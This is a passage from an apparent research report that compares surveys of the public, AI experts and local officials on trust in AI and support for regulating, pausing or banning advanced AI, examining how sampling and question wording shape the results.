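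The respondents came from opt-in panels run by Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and others. Recruiters matched them to the census on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and income, but their views may still not be typical. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) tests this by comparing the usual panels with Prolific, a website where many academics recruit participants. In November and December 2024, 1,099 people from the usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific answered the main AIMS questionnaire. On the usual panels, 66% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 57% on Prolific. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points.

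Prolific's respondents were more liberal and more educated than those on the usual panels, and more of them had held a conversation with a robot or AI (64% compared with 29%). Measured differences like these did not reliably explain the gaps in attitudes, so weighting would probably not have removed those gaps. A panel can distort the level of support without distorting how support relates to trust. But Prolific's respondents also perceived less risk from AI, and perceived risk is the strongest predictor in the 2023 results, so the regression would be worth repeating on both samples.

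### Later evidence

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* provides the closest later test. It surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Before the choice experiment, respondents said how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. As in AIMS, those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity agreed more strongly. Trust in government and trust in technology companies were not significantly related to support for regulation.

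This doesn't refute the AIMS result, because the question was much broader. People who trust OpenAI may agree that AI needs some regulation and still oppose slowing it down. The survey also asked about confidence in government in general, which resembles the direct trust rating that had only a weak relationship in AIMS. And an average over seven countries, including China, could hide a relationship that exists in the United States. Despite these differences, perceived risk predicted support in both surveys, so that finding is safer to rely on.

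In the seven-country survey, respondents with more confidence in their government leaned more strongly towards having government rather than companies write the rules. The researchers had not committed to the trust analyses in advance, so the results are suggestive at best. They raise the possibility that trust is more closely related to whom people want in charge than to how much restriction they want.

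General political outlook may be one of the missing causes. *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) found that people's views on free markets and state intervention were the main predictor of support for regulating AI. Someone who favours free markets might both trust companies and oppose a slowdown, without either view causing the other. Bullock and colleagues controlled for whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, which had no relationship with slowdown support, but that is only a rough measure of views about markets. The Spanish study also cites earlier research in which people who thought policymakers were competent were more supportive of soft AI regulation. Belief in the government's power seems to matter in a similar way in AIMS.

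The partisan makeup of the Americans who trust the government on AI has also changed noticeably since 2023, so the 2023 coefficient may not apply to them now. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%.

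That reversal could help test whether trust in government increases support for slowing AI, because the change of president in January 2025 probably did more to cause it than anything about AI. If trust does increase support, then support should have fallen among Democrats relative to Republicans, unless other events pushed the parties the opposite way. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute ran AIMS again in 2025 with a new supplement. If that supplement repeated the 2023 questions on trust and slowing AI, its data could show whether support shifted this way.

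## Trust in AI and demand for limits in other countries

Americans trust AI far less than people in India, China or Nigeria do, but their answers are typical of a rich country. The largest comparison, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with at least 1,001 people in each country. The University of Melbourne researchers worked independently, though the consulting firm KPMG provided part of their funding.

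Respondents rated how willing they were to trust AI, rely on its output and share information with it, on a scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". Each person answered about one randomly assigned subject: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources. Overall, 46% were at least somewhat willing to trust it. That average gives Estonia as much weight as India, so it isn't the share of the world's population that trusts AI.

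In the 17 countries that the International Monetary Fund classifies as emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in the advanced economies. Nigeria had the highest figure (79%) and Finland the lowest (25%). The two groups overlap: 54% trusted AI in Norway, an advanced economy, compared with 41% in Poland, an emerging one.

### Trust in AI and trust in its regulators

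Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, mostly by phone or face to face. Pew asked them, and 3,605 Americans in March, whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the US and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The table shows some of the answers about people's own countries, from Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, alongside two results from Gillespie and colleagues.

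| | Willing to trust AI | Think current AI rules and safeguards are adequate | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 76% | 73% | 89% |
| China | 68% | 69% | Not surveyed |
| Greece | 46% | 35% | 22% |
| United States | 41% | 29% | 44% |
| Netherlands | 33% | 35% | About two-thirds or more |
| Germany | 32% | 33% | About two-thirds or more |

Germans are more wary of AI than Greeks are, but they are about three times as likely to trust their country to regulate it. Americans have fairly low trust in both AI and their country to regulate it.

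The 2025 Ipsos AI Monitor, which covers 30 countries, has a similar question about governments. According to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, 54% of respondents on average trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48% trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI, a research institute, gives the same 54% average for governments, presumably from the same data. It puts the United States last, at 31%, and Singapore first, at 81%. In Pew's survey, however, Americans were twice as likely as Greeks to trust their own country. It is therefore safer to conclude that American trust is below average than that it is the lowest in the world.

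Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trust the EU to regulate the use of AI, compared with 37% for the US and 27% for China. Trust in the US was highest in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, at 60% or more. Trust in China was highest in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, where more people trusted it than distrusted it.

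People's answers about whom they trust to regulate AI may have little to do with AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the US, compared with 15% of those on the left. Donald Trump, who took office during the fieldwork, probably contributed to this gap. Such figures could change quickly after an election.

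### Why people in emerging economies trust AI more

One explanation is economic optimism. Ipsos found that people were most excited about AI in countries such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, where they were also the most likely to expect it to benefit their economies. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI is more useful where it fills a gap, such as a shortage of doctors. In their survey, 82% of people in emerging economies had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones.

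People in poorer countries trust AI more, but low income by itself can't be the reason. Across the whole sample, 69% of people who placed themselves in a high income group trusted AI, compared with 32% of those in a low one. Economic growth could explain both patterns if people trust AI when they expect to gain from it, since both the rich and people in fast-growing economies would expect to. The survey didn't test this.

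**Experience of use.** In emerging economies, 80% of people used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones, and people who used it more also tended to trust it more. British polling has the same pattern, and Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* describes a sharp divide between users and non-users. But trust fell as use grew in 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Using AI may still make individuals more trusting, but if so, something else outweighed that effect.

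Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked relationships at once, to compare possible sources of trust in AI. The strongest was people's belief that existing safeguards are adequate, combined with their confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. This combination had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks.

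The 0.62 probably overstates the causal effect. One of the statements about safeguards was that there are enough "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, and someone who feels comfortable with AI more or less trusts it already. Institutional confidence also explains less of the gap between advanced and emerging economies if "institutions" means governments. In emerging economies, 65% of people had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest, not much more than the 58% in advanced economies. The difference was much larger for big technology companies, at 84% and 64%. Confidence in government also doesn't easily explain the results in Germany and Greece.

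Perceived risk has a tiny coefficient here, but in the AIMS results it was the best predictor of Americans' support for slowing or banning AI. The two analyses predict different outcomes, trust here and support for limits in AIMS. A person can find a chatbot reliable enough to use every day and still want its maker to slow down, so a country's trust score is a poor guide to how many of its people would support a halt.

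People in China may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the authorities or large Chinese companies. This suspicion is reasonable, but neither survey can test it directly. Such reluctance can't explain the whole pattern, because Nigerians and Indians are freer to criticise their governments and reported even more trust in AI than the Chinese did.

A habit of agreeing with survey statements doesn't explain India's results well either, because it would also have raised the share who agreed that AI regulation is needed. Only 48% of Indians agreed, the lowest share of any country.

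### How far the samples mislead

Online surveys miss people without internet access, who are a large group in poorer countries. Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to each population by age, gender and region, but acknowledge that respondents in emerging economies were more educated than the general public. In their Indian sample, 87% had a university degree. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more likely to live in urban areas than the general public in those countries.

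Graduates were more trusting, with 52% willing to trust AI compared with 39% of other people, so an excess of graduates inflates the Indian figure. A rough correction shows by how much. Suppose that 15% of Indian adults have degrees, and that the 13-point gap applies within India. The correction would then be

$$(0.87 - 0.15) \times 13 \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

That would reduce India's figure from 76% to about 67%, still far above the American 41%. The differences between countries also remained when the researchers controlled for age and education. They don't report a similar check for income, which is more strongly related to trust, or for living in a city. Reweighting also can't correct for the absence of people who are never online if their opinions differ from those of otherwise similar people who are online.

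Pew Research Center avoided most of this problem in India by interviewing people face to face. It still found very high trust, with 89% of Indians trusting their country to regulate AI, though this is different from trusting AI itself. Only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with around half of people in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Those who trusted India to regulate AI were therefore probably expressing confidence in the country more than judging its AI policy.

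### British polls on prohibiting superintelligence

The 47-country and 25-country reports contain no question about slowing, pausing or banning AI. Gillespie and colleagues come closest by asking whether regulation is needed, and 70% of people said it was. But regulation could mean anything from labels on fake videos to a ban, so nobody can use these surveys to rank countries by support for a halt.

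Britain has more direct evidence. On 16 and 17 January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults online for ControlAI, a campaign group, and weighted the answers to represent all UK adults. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports these levels of support:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Require the government's AI Safety Institute to test advanced models | 82% |
| Prohibit AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
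| Halt the "quick development" of superintelligence | 73% |
| Require licences | 71% |
| Prohibit AI that could improve itself recursively | 63% |
| Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |

The 73% who supported halting the quick development of superintelligence could include both people who wanted to stop it altogether and people who only wanted to slow it down. The 60% figure is a better measure of support for a ban. It is 22 points lower than support for mandatory testing, so many Britons who want the government to check AI don't support outlawing the most powerful kind.

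ControlAI campaigns for these measures, and the list includes no costs or arguments against them. An earlier YouGov poll for the group, reported in its *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), found the same level of support, with 60% saying that policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. Two polls for one sponsor can share the same bias, so the match mainly suggests that opinion was stable.

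Research not backed by a campaign group also finds little enthusiasm for superintelligence. Public First, a British research company, found that 21% of UK adults thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, though the other 79% may include people with no view. It also found that 40% hadn't known leading AI companies were aiming for it. NatCen, a British social research institute, found in 2024/25 that 72% of adults supported laws on the use of AI.

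More recent polls show that many Britons dislike and distrust AI companies. In October 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Even so, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI every week. Repeating the 2025 questions would show whether this dislike and distrust have raised support for a ban.

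### What this means for an international agreement

Trust in AI varies much more between countries than support for regulating it. Trust ranged from 25% to 79%, while the share of people who agreed that regulation was needed ranged from 57% to 86% outside India. International law was the most popular form of regulation. Across the 47 countries, 76% of people agreed that international law and regulation should govern AI, and at least 60% agreed in every country.

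To many people in emerging economies, an agreement to slow AI down could look like rich countries delaying a technology that poorer ones need. People there expect more from AI, and 55% think current safeguards are adequate, compared with 37% in advanced economies. Majorities in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates already think there is too much AI regulation. These attitudes may change. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, though in China worry fell slightly.

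Most of these countries could not stop an agreement from working, because the most capable AI comes from the United States and China. Their consent matters more for the agreement's legitimacy, given Scharpf's warning about decisions that affect people who had no vote on them. The immediate obstacle is distrust of the two countries that would have to slow down. Pew Research Center found that only 13% of Americans trust China to regulate AI effectively, but it didn't survey the Chinese about the United States. American voters would have little reason to accept a slowdown that relied on China's word, so an agreement would need inspections or some other way to check compliance.

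A smaller country could also ban superintelligence first. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the UK should prohibit its development domestically and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. The ControlAI polls suggest that most Britons would accept the domestic ban, which would require them to give up little if the leading developers are elsewhere. The polls don't show whether voters in the United States or China would follow, and a ban without those two countries would not stop most work on superintelligence.

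## AI experts and the public answer the same questions: Pew's paired surveys

National polls reach almost no AI developers. The closest large substitute is a pair of surveys in which Pew Research Center asked U.S. adults and AI experts many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 5,410 adults surveyed in August 2024 and 1,013 experts surveyed between August and October 2024. The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public was, but almost as likely to worry that the government would regulate it too weakly.

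### How Pew found its experts

Nobody keeps a list of American AI experts, so McClain and colleagues made one. They collected the names of people who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, dropped those who seemed to live abroad, and emailed the rest. The conferences included NeurIPS, a leading machine learning research meeting, as well as trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit and academic meetings on ethics and government policy. Of the 8,377 people on the list, 12% completed the survey.

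These experts are not a sample of developers. Two-thirds of them (66%) worked at a college or university, and 40% were students. Only 21%, a little over 200 people, worked at a private company, whether or not it built powerful AI. An engineer at OpenAI who hadn't published or spoken at one of these conferences could not have been selected.

Pew weighted its public sample to match the adult population. It couldn't weight the expert sample this way because nobody knows the makeup of the AI expert population, so the expert results represent only the experts who replied.

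### Different hopes, similar worries about regulation

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect a negative effect | 15% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
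| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Worry more that government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

The public's greater uncertainty doesn't explain the gap in optimism. On the 20-year question, 16% of the public and 6% of experts were not sure. Excluding them, about 20% of the public and 60% of experts gave positive answers, and the gap is still about 39 points.

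Experts and the public disagreed most about work. Among experts, 73% thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public, and the figures for the economy were similar (69% and 21%). They hardly disagreed about elections, where 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect.

Experts and the public agree slightly less on regulation than the 56% and 58% suggest, because 28% of experts worried more that the government would go too far, compared with 21% of the public. Among people who took a side, 67% of experts and 73% of the public worried more that regulation would be too weak.

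Pew also didn't specify how the "use" of AI would be regulated, so experts and the public could agree that the rules are likely to be too weak while having very different rules in mind.

People can expect AI to do good and still want more regulation, just as most people think medicines do good and want them tested. The experts also shared several of the public's specific fears. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions, and about two-thirds of experts were highly concerned about people using AI to impersonate others. Ordinary regulation could address these problems without slowing AI development.

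Experts were less likely than the public to expect severe harm from AI. McClain and colleagues asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. 20% of experts and 35% of the public called it extremely or very likely, while 46% of experts and 18% of the public thought it unlikely. In the AIMS survey, perceived risk was the best predictor of support for slowing or banning AI. If the same holds among experts, they should be less willing than the public to support a halt, even though they are about as worried about weak regulation.

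Another 30% of experts called major harm somewhat likely, bringing the share who thought it at least that likely to about half. Most experts still expected AI to be good for the country. "Major harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, so these figures aren't estimates of extreme risk.

### Men and women, universities and companies

Gender was one of the clearest dividing lines among the experts. Of the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36% of the women. Of the women, 24% were more concerned than excited about AI and 64% expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 11% and 81% of the men. The public had a similar but smaller gender gap, with 22% of men and 12% of women expecting a positive effect on the country.

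Men made up 74% of the experts, which raises the overall figure. If half had been women, and each gender had answered as it did, the share expecting a positive effect would have been

$$0.5 \times 63 + 0.5 \times 36 \approx 50\%$$

instead of 56%. Gender therefore accounts for only about 6 points of the 39-point gap with the public. Half of the experts were Asian, and Asian adults were the most hopeful group that Pew reported among the public, but only 31% of them expected a positive effect. Even the women in the expert sample were more optimistic than that.

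Experts at universities and companies differed less about AI itself than about the companies:

| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive effect on the US | 55% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned | 45% | 54% |
| Expect to benefit personally | 75% | 80% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 61% | 50% |
| Little or no confidence in companies | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in government | 56% | 48% |

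With groups of this size, chance could produce differences of up to about 8 points, so several of these rows are weak evidence. The 21-point gap in confidence in companies is much too large to be due to chance. University experts distrusted companies about as much as the public did (60% and 59%), and they outnumbered company experts three to one. The apparent agreement between experts and the public about companies is therefore mostly agreement between academics and the public.

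The company experts' answer is perhaps the more surprising one. They worked in business themselves, yet 39% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. They may have been thinking of companies other than their own.

### Whether anyone should build AI with experiences

Pew didn't ask about a halt. The closest questions in a paired survey come from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. These questions concern only AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive and feel from its own point of view. They include whether developers should ever build such a system and whether governments should regulate or ban it.

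The researchers had published in leading machine-learning conferences or a journal in 2022. They lived in many countries; 45% were in North America, and 78% were academics. Only 6% of those who received an invitation took part. The public sample came from Prolific. In the AIMS comparison, Prolific users perceived less risk from AI than members of other panels did, so this survey may understate the public's caution.

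Respondents rated statements from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree"), with 0 meaning they neither agreed nor disagreed. Dreksler and colleagues left "I don't know" answers out of the averages.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build it | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| Governments should ban it | −0.91 | −0.13 |
| Governments should discourage it | −0.53 | 0.30 |
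| Governments should pass regulation now | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 0.79 | 1.43 |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 0.29 | 0.76 |

An average near zero can hide a lot of disagreement. On regulating now, 20.9% of researchers strongly disagreed, 19.0% somewhat disagreed, 14.8% were neutral, 31.2% somewhat agreed and 10.3% strongly agreed. The remaining 3.8% didn't know, so the average is

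$$\frac{(-2)(20.9) + (-1)(19.0) + (0)(14.8) + (1)(31.2) + (2)(10.3)}{96.2} \approx -0.09$$

Researchers were split almost evenly, with few in the middle. The public was not, since 66% wanted regulation now and 17% disagreed.

Among the public, 41% supported never building such AI and 31% opposed it. Among researchers, 17% supported it and 59% opposed it. Both groups were less supportive of a government ban than of developers holding back, perhaps because some people who think a system should not exist doubt that governments should outlaw it.

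In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 31% of the public supported a ban, while 57% of Prolific respondents in the AIMS survey later that year supported a ban on sentient AI, a closely related idea. Dreksler and colleagues showed each person seven statements at random from a list of fourteen, many of them milder than a ban, and 28% of those asked about a ban were neutral or didn't know. The different wording and the milder statements probably explain much of the difference, though nobody has tested this directly.

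The researchers' doubts about regulation don't necessarily conflict with Pew's finding that most experts worried about rules that were too weak, because the two surveys covered different kinds of AI. Pew asked about AI that people were already using, while the researchers were asked about AI with subjective experience. They gave a median probability of 1% that such AI already existed, and some may have seen no point in regulating it early. Still, 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate it.

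These answers are only a rough guide to what researchers think about halting powerful AI, since a researcher could oppose building AI that can feel and still want ordinary AI to advance as fast as possible.

### A gloomier sample from Europe

The most recent comparison is also the least representative. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. It recruited them in 2025 through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people swap survey responses. Most respondents lived in Europe.

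In this survey, 46% of practitioners and 83% of the public thought AI was having a negative effect on society, while 51% of practitioners and 77% of the public expected a negative effect over the next ten years or so. Practitioners were again more hopeful than the public, but both groups were much more pessimistic than Pew's. Only 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term effect, compared with 56% of Pew's experts.

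How respondents were recruited may explain much of that difference. People with strong feelings about AI have more reason to click on a link about it, and Reddit users aren't typical of any country. Europeans may also be less hopeful than Americans, and opinion may have worsened since 2024. Because the two surveys differ in so many ways, 46% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of AI practitioners who think their field does harm. The survey is mainly useful as another case in which people who work on AI are more positive about it than people who don't.

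Loakman and Lin suggest that some practitioners with negative views stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. That is plausible, so working on AI doesn't prove that someone approves of how it is going.

### Local officials are closer to the public

Hardly any of these surveys cover policy specialists, the outsiders who write the rules for AI or advise on them. The conferences where Pew found its experts included meetings on AI policy, but only 4% of the experts worked at nonprofits and 2% in government, too few to report separately.

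The evidence on elected officials is better, though only at the local level. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

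The officials became less hopeful at the same time. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% were positive and 55% negative. Pew asked about a shorter period and ran its surveys a year after that, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but the officials' 22% is much closer to the public's 17% than to the experts' 56%.

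Officials mostly favoured familiar kinds of regulation, which would govern AI while development continues. Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support, worker retraining 76%, and rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair 72%.

About half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to in the next few years. That expectation probably no longer holds. Officials who feel uninformed may lean on experts for advice, and those experts will tend to be more optimistic about AI than the officials or their voters are.

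### Why experts are more optimistic

On some questions, experts are probably more optimistic than the public partly because they know more about AI. In Pew's surveys, 51% of experts thought AI could already drive people around better than professional drivers, compared with 19% of the public, and experts were better placed to judge. But knowledge doesn't always lead to optimism. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% and 33%), and also more likely to expect fewer for lawyers (38% and 23%).

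Several other results count against knowledge as the main cause. Male and female experts work in the same field but were 27 points apart on AI's effect on the country. About 30% of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey worked in technology outside AI, and their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the other public respondents, though that group was small. And the largest gaps in Pew's data were on jobs and the economy, which most machine-learning researchers don't study.

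Among university experts, 55% expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 63% of company experts and 17% of the public. If financial interest were the main reason for experts' optimism, university experts should have answered more like the public. Experts' employers do seem to affect how far they trust companies, but have much less to do with how they think AI will turn out.

That comparison doesn't rule out self-interest in a broader sense. University researchers gain from the AI boom through grants and the prospect of well-paid jobs, and 75% of them expected AI to benefit them personally. Someone whose career benefits from AI may find it easy to believe that AI is good for the country. Pew could test this with its existing data by comparing the experts with members of the public who also expect to benefit. If the two groups gave similar answers, personal benefit would be a likely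 reason for the gap between experts and the public as a whole.

Self-selection could work in two ways. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer the survey, but that can't account for a gap this large. Only 12% of the people on Pew's list took part. For the whole list to be no more optimistic than the public, the share of the other 88% expecting a positive effect would have to be

$$\frac{17 - 0.12 \times 56}{0.88} \approx 12\%$$

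The people who skipped the survey would have to be less hopeful than the average American about their own field, which is very unlikely.

The other kind of selection happens earlier, when people choose a career. Somebody who thinks AI will do great harm is less likely to spend five years on a doctorate in it. This could produce a large gap between experts and the public even if neither working on AI nor being paid for it changed anyone's opinion. It is hard to test with a single survey, because researchers would need to ask students their views on AI before they choose a subject, then follow them for several years.

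Different values probably matter too, and the best evidence comes from Dreksler and colleagues. Researchers and the public made similar forecasts of when AI with subjective experience would arrive, with a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance, but they disagreed sharply about whether anyone should build it. Some of that disagreement reflects different views of the danger, since the public was more likely to think such AI would threaten humanity. But the two groups were 0.47 points apart on danger and 0.90 apart on never building it, so views of the danger may not explain all of the disagreement. Researchers may also put more value on discovery, or on the freedom to pursue it.

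Values are hard to separate from interests, though. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be able to train AI on publicly available data without explicit consent, and 31% of practitioners said yes, compared with 4% of the public. Practitioners may sincerely believe that public data should be free to use, but using it freely also makes their work cheaper and faster.

Career choice and personal benefit seem the most likely main causes of the gap in optimism between experts and the public, with knowledge playing a smaller part. The cause affects how much weight policymakers should give to experts' optimism. Their optimism would be a reason for the public to worry less if it came from knowing more, but if it exists because optimists go into AI, it is much weaker evidence about the technology and the public could reasonably discount it.

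### The survey of developers that is missing

None of these surveys drew a random sample of people at the companies building powerful AI and asked whether they would support a slowdown, a pause or a ban. Pew's sample included a little over 200 experts from companies of every kind. Dreksler and colleagues included 94 researchers in industry and suggested that a future study focus on those developing the most advanced systems. Statements signed by company staff show that some developers want a slowdown, but not how common that view is, because the signatories chose to sign.

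The existing data are a poor basis for guessing what developers at the leading AI companies think. Company experts were somewhat more optimistic than academics, and these developers might be more optimistic still, since many of them own shares. But they also see the most capable models first, which could make them more worried. The expert answers also date from 2024, and AI has advanced so much since then that both hopes and fears may have changed.

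A random sample of 400 developers would be enough for a proper survey, with a margin of error of about ±5 points if everyone answered. The harder part would be getting a list of staff to sample from and convincing them that their employer would never see their answers. Loakman and Lin collected only broad personal details to protect respondents who might disagree with their organisation's public position.

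## An off switch, safety standards or a ban: how the question changes the answer

Pollsters have asked Americans about halting AI many times since 2023. The share in favour ranges from about a fifth to almost three-quarters, depending mostly on which alternative the pollster offered.

### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training the largest systems for at least six months. On 3 April YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults about the letter and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Of those surveyed, 69% supported the pause, 13% opposed it and 18% weren't sure.

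The question mentioned the letter's 1,000 signatories and their fears, but no argument on the other side. A few days later YouGov gave 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions at random:

| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| Original wording | 61% | 19% |
| Original wording, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research | 60% | 20% |

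YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, so chance alone could produce a gap of 7 points, and the test would have missed a modest effect. Support for the original wording also fell from 69% to 61% between the two polls, a bigger difference than any between the versions. The second poll first asked about nine ways humanity might end, which may have made AI look like one worry among many.

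Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a version of the question meant to put less pressure on people to agree. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and briefly described the opposing view of other technology leaders. In a sample of 2,444 adults, weighted to represent the country, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

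Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower support. The wording probably explains part of the gap, since people have less reason to defer to technology leaders who disagree with each other. The neutral option also drew some people away from both sides, but it can't explain the whole gap, because 67% of those who took a side supported the pause, compared with 75% for YouGov's two-sided version. The sample may explain some of the rest, since Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, whose users saw less risk in AI than members of other panels did in the later AIMS comparison.

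### Three approaches, two at a time

The AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026 offered 1,007 likely voters three approaches to regulation, in pairs. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording, which comes to this:

- No regulation: the companies that make AI face no additional rules, and users are responsible for anything illegal they do with it.
- Standards: companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails that prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
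- A ban: building AI more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being", until research proves that such systems would be safe.

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards over no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Standards over a ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |
| A ban over no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |

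The remaining respondents were not sure. Voters as a whole, and each party separately, ranked standards first, the ban second and no regulation last.

Majorities don't have to be this consistent. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each member's own ranking is consistent, because a different majority decides each pair. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then often choose the winner. Here standards beat both alternatives, so a legislature with these preferences would end up with standards whatever order it voted in, and the ban could win only if standards never came to a vote.

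Someone could truthfully report from this one survey that 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI, or that 21% did. If everyone answered all three questions, as the published results suggest, the overlap between the two groups is limited. At most 21 of the 63 points can come from people who preferred the ban to standards. The other

$$63 - 21 = 42 \text{ points}$$

must come from people who chose standards, or weren't sure, once standards were available. At least two-thirds of the ban's supporters in the first pairing therefore didn't choose it in the second. The AI Policy Institute reads the 63% as a refusal of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, and the numbers support that reading.

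The 21% is roughly the largest share of people who could have the ban as their first choice, but people who put standards first may still find a ban acceptable. Paired comparisons also can't directly show what people would pick from a longer list. A four-option question in September 2026 did show this.

In the same survey, an even higher share of voters, 82%, supported something close to a ban. They agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. At least 48% of voters must have agreed with this and also chosen standards over the ban (82 + 66 − 100). They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because the ban would have made any AI more powerful than today's illegal, while the statement covered only AI smarter than humans and didn't mention the law.

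The wording of the standards option probably also increased support for it. It described guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control, as if companies knew how to build them, so a voter who chose standards may have been choosing a world in which the safety problem has a solution. Many supporters of a ban want one because they think nobody knows how to build such guardrails. If they are right, and a government enforced the standards literally, no company could release a model capable of escaping control, and the standards would work much like a ban.

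### One proposal at a time

Most polls on a halt describe a single proposal and ask whether people support it. In *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, the polling company Verasight reports a survey of 1,509 adults, conducted between 30 July and 4 August 2025. It asked them about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". Of the respondents, 67% were in favour, 16% opposed and 17% unsure.

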